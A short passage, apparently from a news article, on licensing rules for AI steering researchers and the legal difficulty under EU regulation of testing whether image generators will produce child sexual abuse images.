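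The rules are a minor inconvenience for most steering researchers, who can share their contact details, accept a non-commercial licence and then work with the files as they like. People who test safeguards face a harder problem, because checking whether a generator will produce child sexual abuse images can mean producing something illegal. The EU regulation allows legitimate testing of this kind only where national law provides a defence, so the same experiment could be a crime in some member states but not others.
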